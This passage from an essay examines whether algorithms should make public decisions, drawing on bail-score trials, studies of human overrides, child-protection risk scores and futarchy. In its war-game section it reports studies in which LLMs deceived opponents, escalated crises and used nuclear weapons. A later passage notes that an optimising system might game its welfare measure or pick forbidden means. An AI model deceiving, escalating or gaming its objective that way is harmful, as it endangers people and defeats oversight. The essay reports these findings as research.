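People who will not reoffend are nearly four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. A court could equalize these error rates by using a higher threshold for group A, but it would then release some people in A while jailing people in B with the same risk. Except in unusual cases, such as when both groups reoffend equally often, no score can meet both standards of fairness, equal error rates and equal treatment of people with the same risk.

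The gap between the groups may also come partly from the data. Many studies count new arrests, and a group the police watch more closely will have more arrests even if it commits no more crime. Missed court dates are a better measure in this respect, because courts record them whatever the police do. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial scores generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though in three studies they did worse for defendants of colour. The studies mostly checked whether a label meant the same thing in each group, so scores that passed this check could still have had error rates as unequal as those in the table.

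### A trial in a Wisconsin court

Kleinberg's simulation estimated what would happen if a court followed every recommendation from an algorithm. Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested what happens when judges see an algorithm's scores but still make the decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which the judge would receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scored the risk that a defendant would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turned these scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature, based partly on the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it would tolerate.

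Random assignment gives researchers another way to deal with selective labels. Suppose 75 of every 100 defendants would commit no crime if released on a signature. Since chance decides which cases come with a score, that number should be about the same with and without one. If judges release 62 of the 75 on a signature when they see the score and 60 when they don't, they needlessly require cash from 13 defendants with the score and 15 without it. Researchers can't observe the 75, but they can count the 62 and the 60, and the difference between those counts must equal the difference in needless bail.

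*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis by a team that included Imai, used this method on 1,891 first arrests. Showing judges the score made no clear difference to how often they were wrong about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5% when they could. They required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

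Replacing the judges with the PSA recommendation would have led to worse decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and many of the additional people required to pay would have stayed out of trouble without it. The researchers also gave Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, the same facts about each defendant and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judges and made more mistakes overall, though this is weak evidence of how current LLMs would decide.

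These comparisons treat a needless bail decision and a wrong release as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how bad needless bail was relative to a wrong release. For violent crime, the judge alone was better than the recommendation alone if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad, which is a threshold of 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26%, in the rule above. For missed court dates, the minimum ratio was 1.63, a threshold of 62%. Below those thresholds, the data could not show which was better. The data did not clearly favour the recommendation at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

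Even the best way the researchers found to combine judges' decisions with the system's recommendations would have helped little. It used the recommendation only for defendants with high scores and a warning for violence. With new crimes as the outcome, it would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point. The data were interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and all came from one county. Cash bail also doesn't always mean jail, since some defendants pay and go home.

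### Why the simulation and the trial disagree

The two studies tested different tools. Kleinberg's algorithm learned its own rules from a large number of New York cases, while the PSA is a points table that other courts also use. The PSA may simply predict less well.

The two studies also set the threshold differently. To estimate the reduction in crime, Kleinberg and colleagues had the algorithm jail as many people as the judges did, so it could do better only by choosing better whom to jail. In Wisconsin, the recommendation had its own threshold, under which far more defendants had to pay bail. In *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the economist Alex Albright separates predictions from recommendations because a recommendation adds a judgement about which level of risk calls for bail. The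 needless bail in Wisconsin may come more from that judgement than from bad predictions. Using the score to require cash from only the riskiest 25% of defendants, the same share as the judges did, would test its predictions more directly.

Llama 3 had a similar problem. The researchers told it to require bail if the risks of missed court dates and new crimes were "too high", and to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary jail was too high. They did not define "too high", so the model had to supply its own weights for how bad each outcome would be.

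Finally, nobody could overrule the algorithm in the simulation, whereas the Wisconsin judges could ignore the score and went against its recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw the score. (Premise 4 covers whether such overrides help.) So the trial does not refute the simulation. An algorithm that ranks defendants well could still improve bail decisions if a court followed it, but a court cannot expect the same gain from giving its judges an ordinary score.

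Evidence from other courts also suggests modest effects. In a review of 22 studies, courts that introduced risk tools had slightly less jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool in Virginia that recommended some offenders for alternatives to prison. They estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, so by that aim these would have been better decisions, though perhaps not from the point of view of the victims of the extra crimes.

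### Decisions that happen only once

A court can count its mistakes because it sees thousands of defendants. The minister decides on her ban only once, but schools can later compare their test scores with those elsewhere. A president in a military crisis has much less evidence for judging a decision. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba instead of bombing the Soviet missile sites there, and the crisis ended without a war. That doesn't prove the blockade was the better choice, because bombing might also have ended without a war.

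Suppose one adviser's plans carry a 10% risk of war and another's carry a 30% risk, but nobody knows which adviser is which. The president picks one at random and there is no war. Peace follows the safer adviser's plans 90% of the time and the riskier adviser's 70%, so the chance that she picked the safer adviser rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. It would take twelve peaceful crises in a row with the same adviser to raise that chance above 95%.

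In principle the threshold rule still applies. If a war is a thousand times as bad as backing down needlessly, the president should back down whenever standing firm carries a risk of war above about 0.1%. But distinguishing a risk of 0.05% from a risk of 0.2% would take a record of thousands of crises, and no adviser or system has such a record.

In the 2024 paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had LLMs run eight imaginary countries in war games. All five LLMs they tested escalated conflicts, often unpredictably, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. No people played, so the study could not show whether officials would have escalated less.

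*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and LLMs handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the LLMs simulated such teams in separate games. The LLMs and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed on many individual actions, and the LLMs could be more aggressive. The LLMs' choices also depended on which model was used and on whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. Those discussions were implausibly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did.

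In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer LLMs, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned at length about what those opponents believed. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. The LLMs sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew. They played only against each other, so these games also lack a human comparison.

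Such games can reveal faults. If an LLM bombs the missile sites under one wording of a scenario and blockades the island under another, and the change in wording should not matter, at least one of the choices was wrong, even if nobody knows which was right. Simulated teams that behave the same whether their members are pacifists or sociopaths are also a poor guide to what real teams would do.

Games are much weaker evidence about who decides better. The experts' choices aren't necessarily right, and a threat that looks reckless may prevent a war. The experts also know that nobody will be hurt if they are wrong. An LLM may treat the scenario as a story, in which crises usually get worse before they end. Winning is also weak evidence of good judgment, because the designer decides how the game responds to each move. If the designer assumes that opponents back down when threatened, the most aggressive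 player will win. McEvoy's idea of simulating what would have happened under other choices has the same problem.

People can score only some of the predictions behind a crisis decision. If the president orders a blockade, they can score a system's forecast of whether the rival's ships would turn back by Friday as soon as Saturday, but they can never score its forecast for the option she rejected.

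## Whether a person who can overrule the system improves the result

Premise 4 is that people who may overrule a system make its decisions worse on the whole. Most bail judges in one large American city did make decisions worse by overruling the system. But social workers who used a risk score to decide which families to investigate probably did better than the score would have done alone. Much seems to depend on what information people have that the system lacks, and on whether they can tell when it matters.

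### When a second look helps

Suppose the phone ban has passed and 100 pupils ask to keep their phones for medical reasons. A system grants or refuses each request and gets 80 right. An official may overrule it, and the table shows three ways she could use that power.

| When she overrules | Mistakes she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
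| Whenever a decision looks wrong to her | 15 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 75 |
| Only when she knows a relevant fact the system lacks | 6 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 85 |

The official in the second row can tell three times out of four whether the system has made a mistake. She still makes the result worse, because the system is right four times as often as it is wrong, so she overturns more right decisions than wrong ones. The official in the third row misses most of the mistakes, but she hardly ever overrules a right decision.

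If a wrong refusal is as bad as a wrong approval, she should overrule the system only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. It makes 20 mistakes for every 80 right decisions, so whatever makes her suspicious must be more than four times as common among its mistakes as among its right decisions. In the second row it is only three times as common (75% of mistakes against 25% of right decisions), and in the third it is 24 times as common. If the system got 95 of 100 requests right, the ratio would have to be more than 19. Overruling a more accurate system therefore takes stronger evidence, and an official whose overrides helped last year may do harm after an upgrade.

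An official who has information the system lacks also needs to recognise when it should change the decision. Suppose every pupil sends a doctor's letter that the system can't read, but only seven letters contain anything that, like Meehl's broken leg, changes the case. If the official finds all the letters moving, she will overrule the system far too often.

She may also overrule the system because she weighs the mistakes differently than it does. Refusing a phone to a diabetic pupil who needs it is worse than letting a healthy pupil keep one, so she might grant a request that the system is probably right to refuse. The ministry could get the same result by changing the system's threshold. A fair test of premise 4 has to separate disagreements about how bad each mistake is from disagreements about the facts.

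### Judges who overruled a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for those who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. The judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in 54% of those where it recommended jail.

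These figures alone don't show who was better at predicting, because a lenient judge may agree with the algorithm about every defendant's risk and simply accept more of it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores, and so would a judge who differed from it only in accepting more risk. If only 14 of those 80 would miss court or be arrested again, the judge chose worse than the algorithm, however lenient she is.

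Because of selective labels, the researchers had to estimate how the algorithm's 80 would have behaved. They could use other judges' cases because the court assigned cases roughly at random. Suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants with scores this low see 16.5% of those they release get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 17%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases all such defendants gives 17.5%, or 14 out of 80.

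On average, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. This makes it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other aim.

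The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They had similar politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a second formula that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm had. The better judges' decisions turned out better than the formula's, so what they added was useful, while the worse judges' decisions turned out worse. The school inspector was like the worse judges, because her moods made her less accurate than her own rule.

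Some of what misled the worse judges had little to do with risk. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the file. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the worse judges' release rate also dropped by about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

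The judges normally decided from a written report before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned defendants might learn more, or might be misled by the answers. The study also did not test whether the algorithm's threshold was sensible. A judge can be worse than an algorithm at ranking defendants and still be right to reject a threshold that is too harsh, as the judges in the Wisconsin trial may have been.

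### Who gets the blame

A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone who then commits a robbery, but not when she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that this may push judges towards harshness even when they have a good forecast.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to study how recommendations affect judges' decisions. Judges there already saw whether a points table rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. About 90% of cases were rated low or moderate, but in the months before June 2011 judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. The legislature then recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing the points table or the risk levels.

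Defendants with 13 points counted as moderate risk and those with 14 as high risk, so only the first group got the new recommendation. Judges might have treated the two groups differently because of the labels, so Albright measured how much the difference grew after the law changed. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, though judges could easily have recognized them as low-risk without a computer.

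Albright attributes the change to judges being able to share the blame for a decision with whoever wrote the recommendation they followed. Judges may also have been deferring to the legislature, which had just told them what it wanted. Either way, they changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants, so some of their earlier harshness was not based on their assessment of risk.

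Following the system also protects an official from blame when its recommendation is bad. If the system refuses a diabetic pupil's request to use a phone and the official agrees, she can blame the system if the pupil collapses. If she overrules it and the pupil uses the phone to cheat in an exam, she alone is blamed. She may therefore rarely use her right to overrule the system.

### Trusting a system too much or too little

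Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reviews research that found people make more of these errors when the system has been consistently accurate. Human checks therefore become less careful as the system improves and its mistakes become rarer.

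People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts, even though it still did better than the human alternative. An official who remembers one pupil the system treated badly may overrule it for months. The same official could also trust it too much. In another experiment the paper cites, people monitoring a system were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

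Kahn and colleagues looked for both problems among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

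In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, gives estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public. Military training may explain why the groups differed, but the study can't show this, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

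Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust. The cadets faced 1,180 easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 easy rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which suggests it includes those in which the advice merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

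Professionals sometimes seem to barely react to a score. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting who would get in, but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Admissions officers saw a score from one model, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

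This result is partly reassuring, because an applicant's future should not depend on which of two equally good models the university used. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the result is compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise such an applicant's chances by a quarter. We also can't tell from it whether the officers were using the scores wisely or ignoring them. If they were ignoring them, human judgement stayed intact, but the university was paying for a system that had no effect.

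### People and AI systems in hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and gains were significantly greater in tasks where they created something, such as a piece of writing.

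The effect depends on whether people or the AI system performed better, and that difference matters more for premise 4 than the average does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where people were better, adding the system improved on their work by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the system was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. If premise 1 is true and systems catch up with the best experts, more decisions will move into the second group.

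In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They covered 420 papers, with almost entirely new studies, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

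Both analyses are slightly unfair to the combinations. They compare each combination with whichever of the person or the system did better alone, which is known only once the results are in, and the better performer will sometimes have been lucky. Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. Research on radiologists suggests one way the gap could arise. The radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system's predictions and treated those predictions as independent of their own. If a doctor and a system both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate signs would be.

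Results were better when people and AI systems handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this, but the finding fits the table of phone requests. An official can learn something new by phoning school nurses, but probably won't by rereading a form the system has already processed.

### Deciding which families to visit

Child protection provides the best evidence against premise 4. American agencies receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate, and have to decide within minutes which families to visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a risk score in one county, with 4,681 reports. A team of about five social workers made each decision. For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter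 foster care within two years. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

With the score available, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families than before. Investigations rose among children who later turned out to be at risk of harm but not among children with high scores in general, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills think the workers were judging how much a visit would help a child (the treatment effect), while the score was a forecast of risk. A visit may not reduce the danger to a child at high risk, but it may do a lot for a child at lower risk whose mother has just moved in with a violent man.

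The teams' notes suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, which workers would otherwise have had to piece together. Their discussions then focused more on recent changes in the family. The algorithm had no access to some of this information, so the arrangement met the first condition for a useful override.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score probably also did better than the score alone would have done. This is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the trial directly showed only that workers did better with the score than without it. The law and practical difficulties ruled out letting the algorithm decide for some families, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have done alone.

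*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a second randomised trial with the same limit, covering 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster care to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. This may mean that fewer children were harmed, but there are also fewer chances for anyone to report maltreatment at home when a child is in foster care.

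Research in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, looked more directly at overrides. Hotline workers there see a similar score, and the county's human services department says they are always free to treat it as one part of a wider assessment (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. Lee and colleagues report that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Evidently, the workers were still assessing the families themselves as well as using the score.

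Another study in the same county found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Overrides can also widen such gaps. In Kentucky, judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, so neither result shows whether people or the algorithm predicted better.

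### Removing, limiting or redesigning overrides

The case for removing overrides is strongest where many similar decisions have measurable results and an agreed aim, as with bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, an algorithm with the final say could have released as many people with less misconduct. But it would also have prevented the best judges from improving on its decisions, and nobody could have corrected individual decisions if it had developed a fault like Allegheny's.

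Taking away judges' power to overrule risk scores wouldn't remove human discretion. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial risk scores, many of them officers who prepare the scores for the court. In Virginia, these officers can formally overrule a recommendation if they explain why in writing. Some also admitted to influencing the score less openly. They have to decide, for instance, whether a man with irregular jobs counts as employed for 20 hours a week. If an officer enters "unemployed", the resulting score appears to come from the algorithm alone, whereas a judge's decision to overrule a score is at least recorded.

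A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rely on. If a judge releases 500 people and her true misconduct rate is 16%, luck could move the observed rate up or down by three points, more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Choosing judges by experience wouldn't work, since the better and worse judges had about the same amount.

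Limiting overrides to certain cases is more practical. The ministry could allow an official to overrule a phone decision only if she names a relevant fact that the system did not have. A doctor could then review a random sample of requests, including some where the official did not overrule the system, to see which kinds of reason tend to lead to correct overrides. If officials are usually right when they cite a new diagnosis but usually wrong when they cite a parent who sounded sincere, they can learn that, and the ministry can add diagnoses to the system's data. The ministry should also protect officials who act on a reason with a good record if a case goes wrong.

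The child-protection trials suggest that redesigning how people work with the system would help more than banning overrides. The workers in Grimon and Mills's trial knew what went into the score, had information of their own and discussed each case in a group. The trial did not vary these features one at a time, so it can't show which of them mattered. The most useful next experiment would randomly compare different rules for overriding the system, which none of the studies here did.

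On this evidence, premise 4 is often true but too broad. A general right to overrule a good system, with no new information and no check on the results, is likely to make decisions worse. But the evidence does not justify removing that right everywhere. The minister could find out whether her officials use it well by checking a few hundred phone requests. She can't test her own decision to overrule the system on the ban this way, because she will make it only once.

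## Whether people can set the goals and leave the means to the system

Premise 5 holds that people can set the goals and that goals can be separated from the means of reaching them. If so, the minister would still tell the system what to aim for even if she lost her power to overrule it. The premise is most believable where people already agree on what counts as success and can measure it. It is less believable for the phone ban, because many people will find out what they want from schools only by looking at the options.

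### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The clearest version of this division of labour is futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposes in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007). Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people betting on markets determine which policies will raise it. He argues that democracies often adopt policies that hurt most voters even though somebody knew better, and that betting markets are good at drawing out such knowledge. These markets had forecast American presidential elections more accurately than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons.

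For the phone ban, futarchy would work like this.

1. Parliament defines welfare as a number between 0 and 1 and says which agencies will measure it.
2. Somebody proposes the ban and pays a fee.
3. Two markets open, both trading an asset that will pay the welfare figure in dollars, so that a welfare of 0.62 pays 62 cents. The ban market cancels all its trades unless the ban becomes law. The no-ban market cancels all its trades if it does.
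4. If the price in the ban market is clearly higher, the ban becomes law.
5. The agencies later publish the welfare figure, and the traders whose bets still stand collect their money.

Suppose the price is 59 cents in the ban market and 60 cents in the no-ban market. A trader who has studied phone bans thinks welfare would be 0.62 with a ban, so she buys in the ban market. If the ban fails, she gets her money back. If it passes and she is right, she makes 3 cents on each asset. Her purchases also push up the price in the ban market, and once it is clearly above 60 cents, the ban passes.

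Hanson suggests that a proposer might pay $100,000 and get back ten times as much if the market approved the policy. He also suggests that the price gap might have to stay at least twice as large as the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers for two weeks. Another market could veto the ban if its prices implied that the ban would lower welfare as parliament will define it a year later. This would let people block a policy that exploits a mistake in today's definition.

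Hanson had human traders in mind, but AI systems could trade too, or a single expert system could replace the market. The elected body would still set only the goals. Hanson thinks central banks would be a good place to try the idea before a whole country does. Specialists in monetary policy mostly agree that they want high growth, low inflation and low unemployment, and argue mainly about how to achieve them.

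### Do the prices show what a policy does?

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight objected that these markets produce conditional forecasts, while a government choosing a policy needs causal ones. An example with two coins shows that letting the market make the decision does not solve the problem.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Based on what people know at the start, A is the better choice. But suppose the truth about B will come out before trading ends. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get refunds. If it always lands heads, they will collect $1. A contract on B is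 therefore a bargain even at 90 cents, so B's early price makes it look much better than A.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders did bid B far above A. Once they learned what kind of coin it was, the prices were right. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices are biased whenever news can arrive between the price and the decision. His remedy is to announce the time of the decision just beforehand and let insiders trade. If the date is uncertain, the market can treat "wait" as one more option on each possible date. That should work for a central bank with a fixed calendar, but it would be harder for a minister whose coalition partner may force a decision at any time.

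Critics also worry that rich people could buy the policies they want by pushing prices up. Hanson replies that if someone does this without good information, other traders can easily profit by pushing the price back, and he cites laboratory and field experiments in support. Both disputes are about markets more than about premise 5. An expert system that predicted treatment effects directly would avoid them, but it would still need a measure of welfare.

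### Can a country put its values into one measure?

The economist Tyler Cowen said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. Hanson's design illustrates the difficulty. He notes that representatives who wanted a particular road could add a large bonus for building it to the definition of welfare, and the market would then have to approve the road. He would let courts strike down such definitions, but he would also let the definition count some actions as good or bad in themselves. If parliament gives searches of pupils' bags a large negative weight, a judge must decide whether the weight expresses the value of children's privacy or is a policy in disguise, when it could plausibly be both.

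Another critic, Sunil Suri, asked whether people could agree on one value to work towards. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson answers that anyone who wants to act consistently must combine all their values into a single scale, so every consistent form of government faces the same demand. This is standard decision theory for one person, but a parliament can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose its members fall into three equal groups:

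| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full ban | Ban during lessons | No ban |
| B | Ban during lessons | No ban | Full ban |
| C | No ban | Full ban | Ban during lessons |

Two-thirds of the members prefer a full ban to a ban during lessons, two-thirds prefer a ban during lessons to no ban, and two-thirds prefer no ban to a full ban. No single measure can rank the options in line with all three majorities, so whoever writes the formula has to go against one of them. Hanson accepts that such cycles might become more common if voters were better informed, although the cycles do not seem to be a large problem in practice.

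Rethink Priorities' *Issues with futarchy* warns that an official measure of welfare would be open to corruption and to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Hanson replies that every political system rewards some measure, and that democracies reward votes, which politicians also game. He adds that much already depends on GDP, the total value of what a country produces, and that rich countries have kept its measurement reasonably honest. Several agencies could measure welfare separately, with the middle figure counting as official. The measure could also include things that are hard to quantify, such as the beauty of city centres, which independent commissions could rank.

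The comparison with votes is only partly fair, because voters can punish a government for a harm that nobody thought to measure, while a formula leaves out that harm until somebody amends it.

### Small changes in the weights

Suppose everyone accepts the system's forecasts for the phone ban. The table shows invented effects, compared with no ban, on three scales from 0 to 100. Each total is the weighted sum of the effects, with the weights listed in column order.

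| | Attainment | Wellbeing | Contact with parents | Total with weights of 50%, 30%, 20% | Total with weights of 45%, 30%, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | +4 | +2 | −6 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Ban during lessons | +2 | +1 | −1 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| No ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system recommends a full ban if contact with parents gets 20% of the weight, but only a ban during lessons if it gets 25%. As with the cost threshold in bail, better forecasts cannot determine which weight is right, and few members of parliament could say whether they meant 20% or 25%.

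When parliament averages everyone's weights, two options can score almost the same even though the choice between them matters a great deal to some people. Someone who holds the second set of weights loses only 0.05 if parliament wrongly chooses the full ban, so the mistake hardly matters to them. But a mother who puts 60% of the weight on contact and 20% on each of the other outcomes would score the full ban at −2.4 and the ban during lessons at 0.

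The weights would not matter if one option were best on all three outcomes. Ministers probably face few such choices, because improvements that involve no trade-off tend not to need a minister's decision.

### What a stated objective leaves out

The averages in the table do not show how a loss is spread among pupils. A loss of 6 points of contact could mean that every pupil loses 6, or that one pupil in ten loses 60, perhaps because those pupils look after a sick parent.

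Hanson's framework can take some account of this. One measure he suggests adds up the square roots of the groups' incomes. Suppose two groups have incomes of 81 and 49 under one policy, and 121 and 16 under another. The more unequal policy produces a higher total income, 137 instead of 130. But its square roots add up to 15 (11 + 4), compared with 16 (9 + 7) for the more equal policy, so this measure favours the more equal policy. Someone still has to choose the groups in advance. If the statistics office groups pupils by region and family income, the averages again won't show how pupils who care for a sick parent are doing.

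An objective also does little to rule out unacceptable means. A system with the goals in the table might recommend searching bags or installing software that reads pupils' messages. Parliament can rule out the methods it thinks of by penalising them in the formula or by letting courts protect certain rights, both of which Hanson suggests. But the better a system is at finding means, the more likely it is to find one that nobody thought to forbid. It may also find ways to raise the measure without helping anyone, such as giving pupils the wellbeing survey on the last day before the holidays. Hanson recognises that futarchy could magnify such errors. He compares them to the problems that firms face, and often manage to contain, when they pay managers or salespeople by results.

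Some people will not know what they want until they see the options. A father may say in a survey that contact with his daughter during the school day hardly matters to him, then change his mind when he reads the draft phone ban and realises that she could not tell him she had missed the bus.

Hanson's procedure for writing the measure allows for this. Representatives would start with something like GDP, and anyone who wanted to change it would point to real or imaginary choices that the new definition got right and the old one got wrong. This is a sensible way to discover what people value, but it requires them to judge particular choices and work back to the goals. They therefore need to keep making the kind of judgement that the system would take over under premise 5. In a variant that Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey, juries or the legislature would judge a random sample of hypothetical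 choices between national outcomes, and traders would bet beforehand on which formula would best match those judgements.

### Using AI to find or combine goals

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tried several ways of involving AI in choosing goals. Their AI systems were much weaker than today's, but who chooses the goal matters as much now as it did then.

In the AI Economist, a team led by Stephan Zheng at the software company Salesforce wrote the goal themselves and had an AI system set income tax in a simulated economy. Other AI agents in the economy gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The agents and the tax-setting system all learned by trial and error, so the taxes had to work even after the agents had found ways to avoid them. An early version from 2020 reported a result 16% better than a well-known formula from tax economics. The main paper was published in *Science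 Advances* in 2022.

The score in that comparison was equality multiplied by productivity. An economy with an output of 100 and an equality of 0.5 scores 50, and one with an output of 80 and an equality of 0.65 scores 52. The second economy therefore ranks higher, although many voters would refuse to give up a fifth of all output for that much more equality. The 16% gain is evidence that the system pursued this goal well in a simulation, but not that anybody shares the goal.

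In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let votes decide instead. Groups of four people played a game. Each round, they received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. One player received 10 coins and the others the same number or fewer. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how to share it out. Under an equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, so she does best by contributing nothing, even though everyone gains if all contribute.

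The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, and an AI system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to play under again for money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
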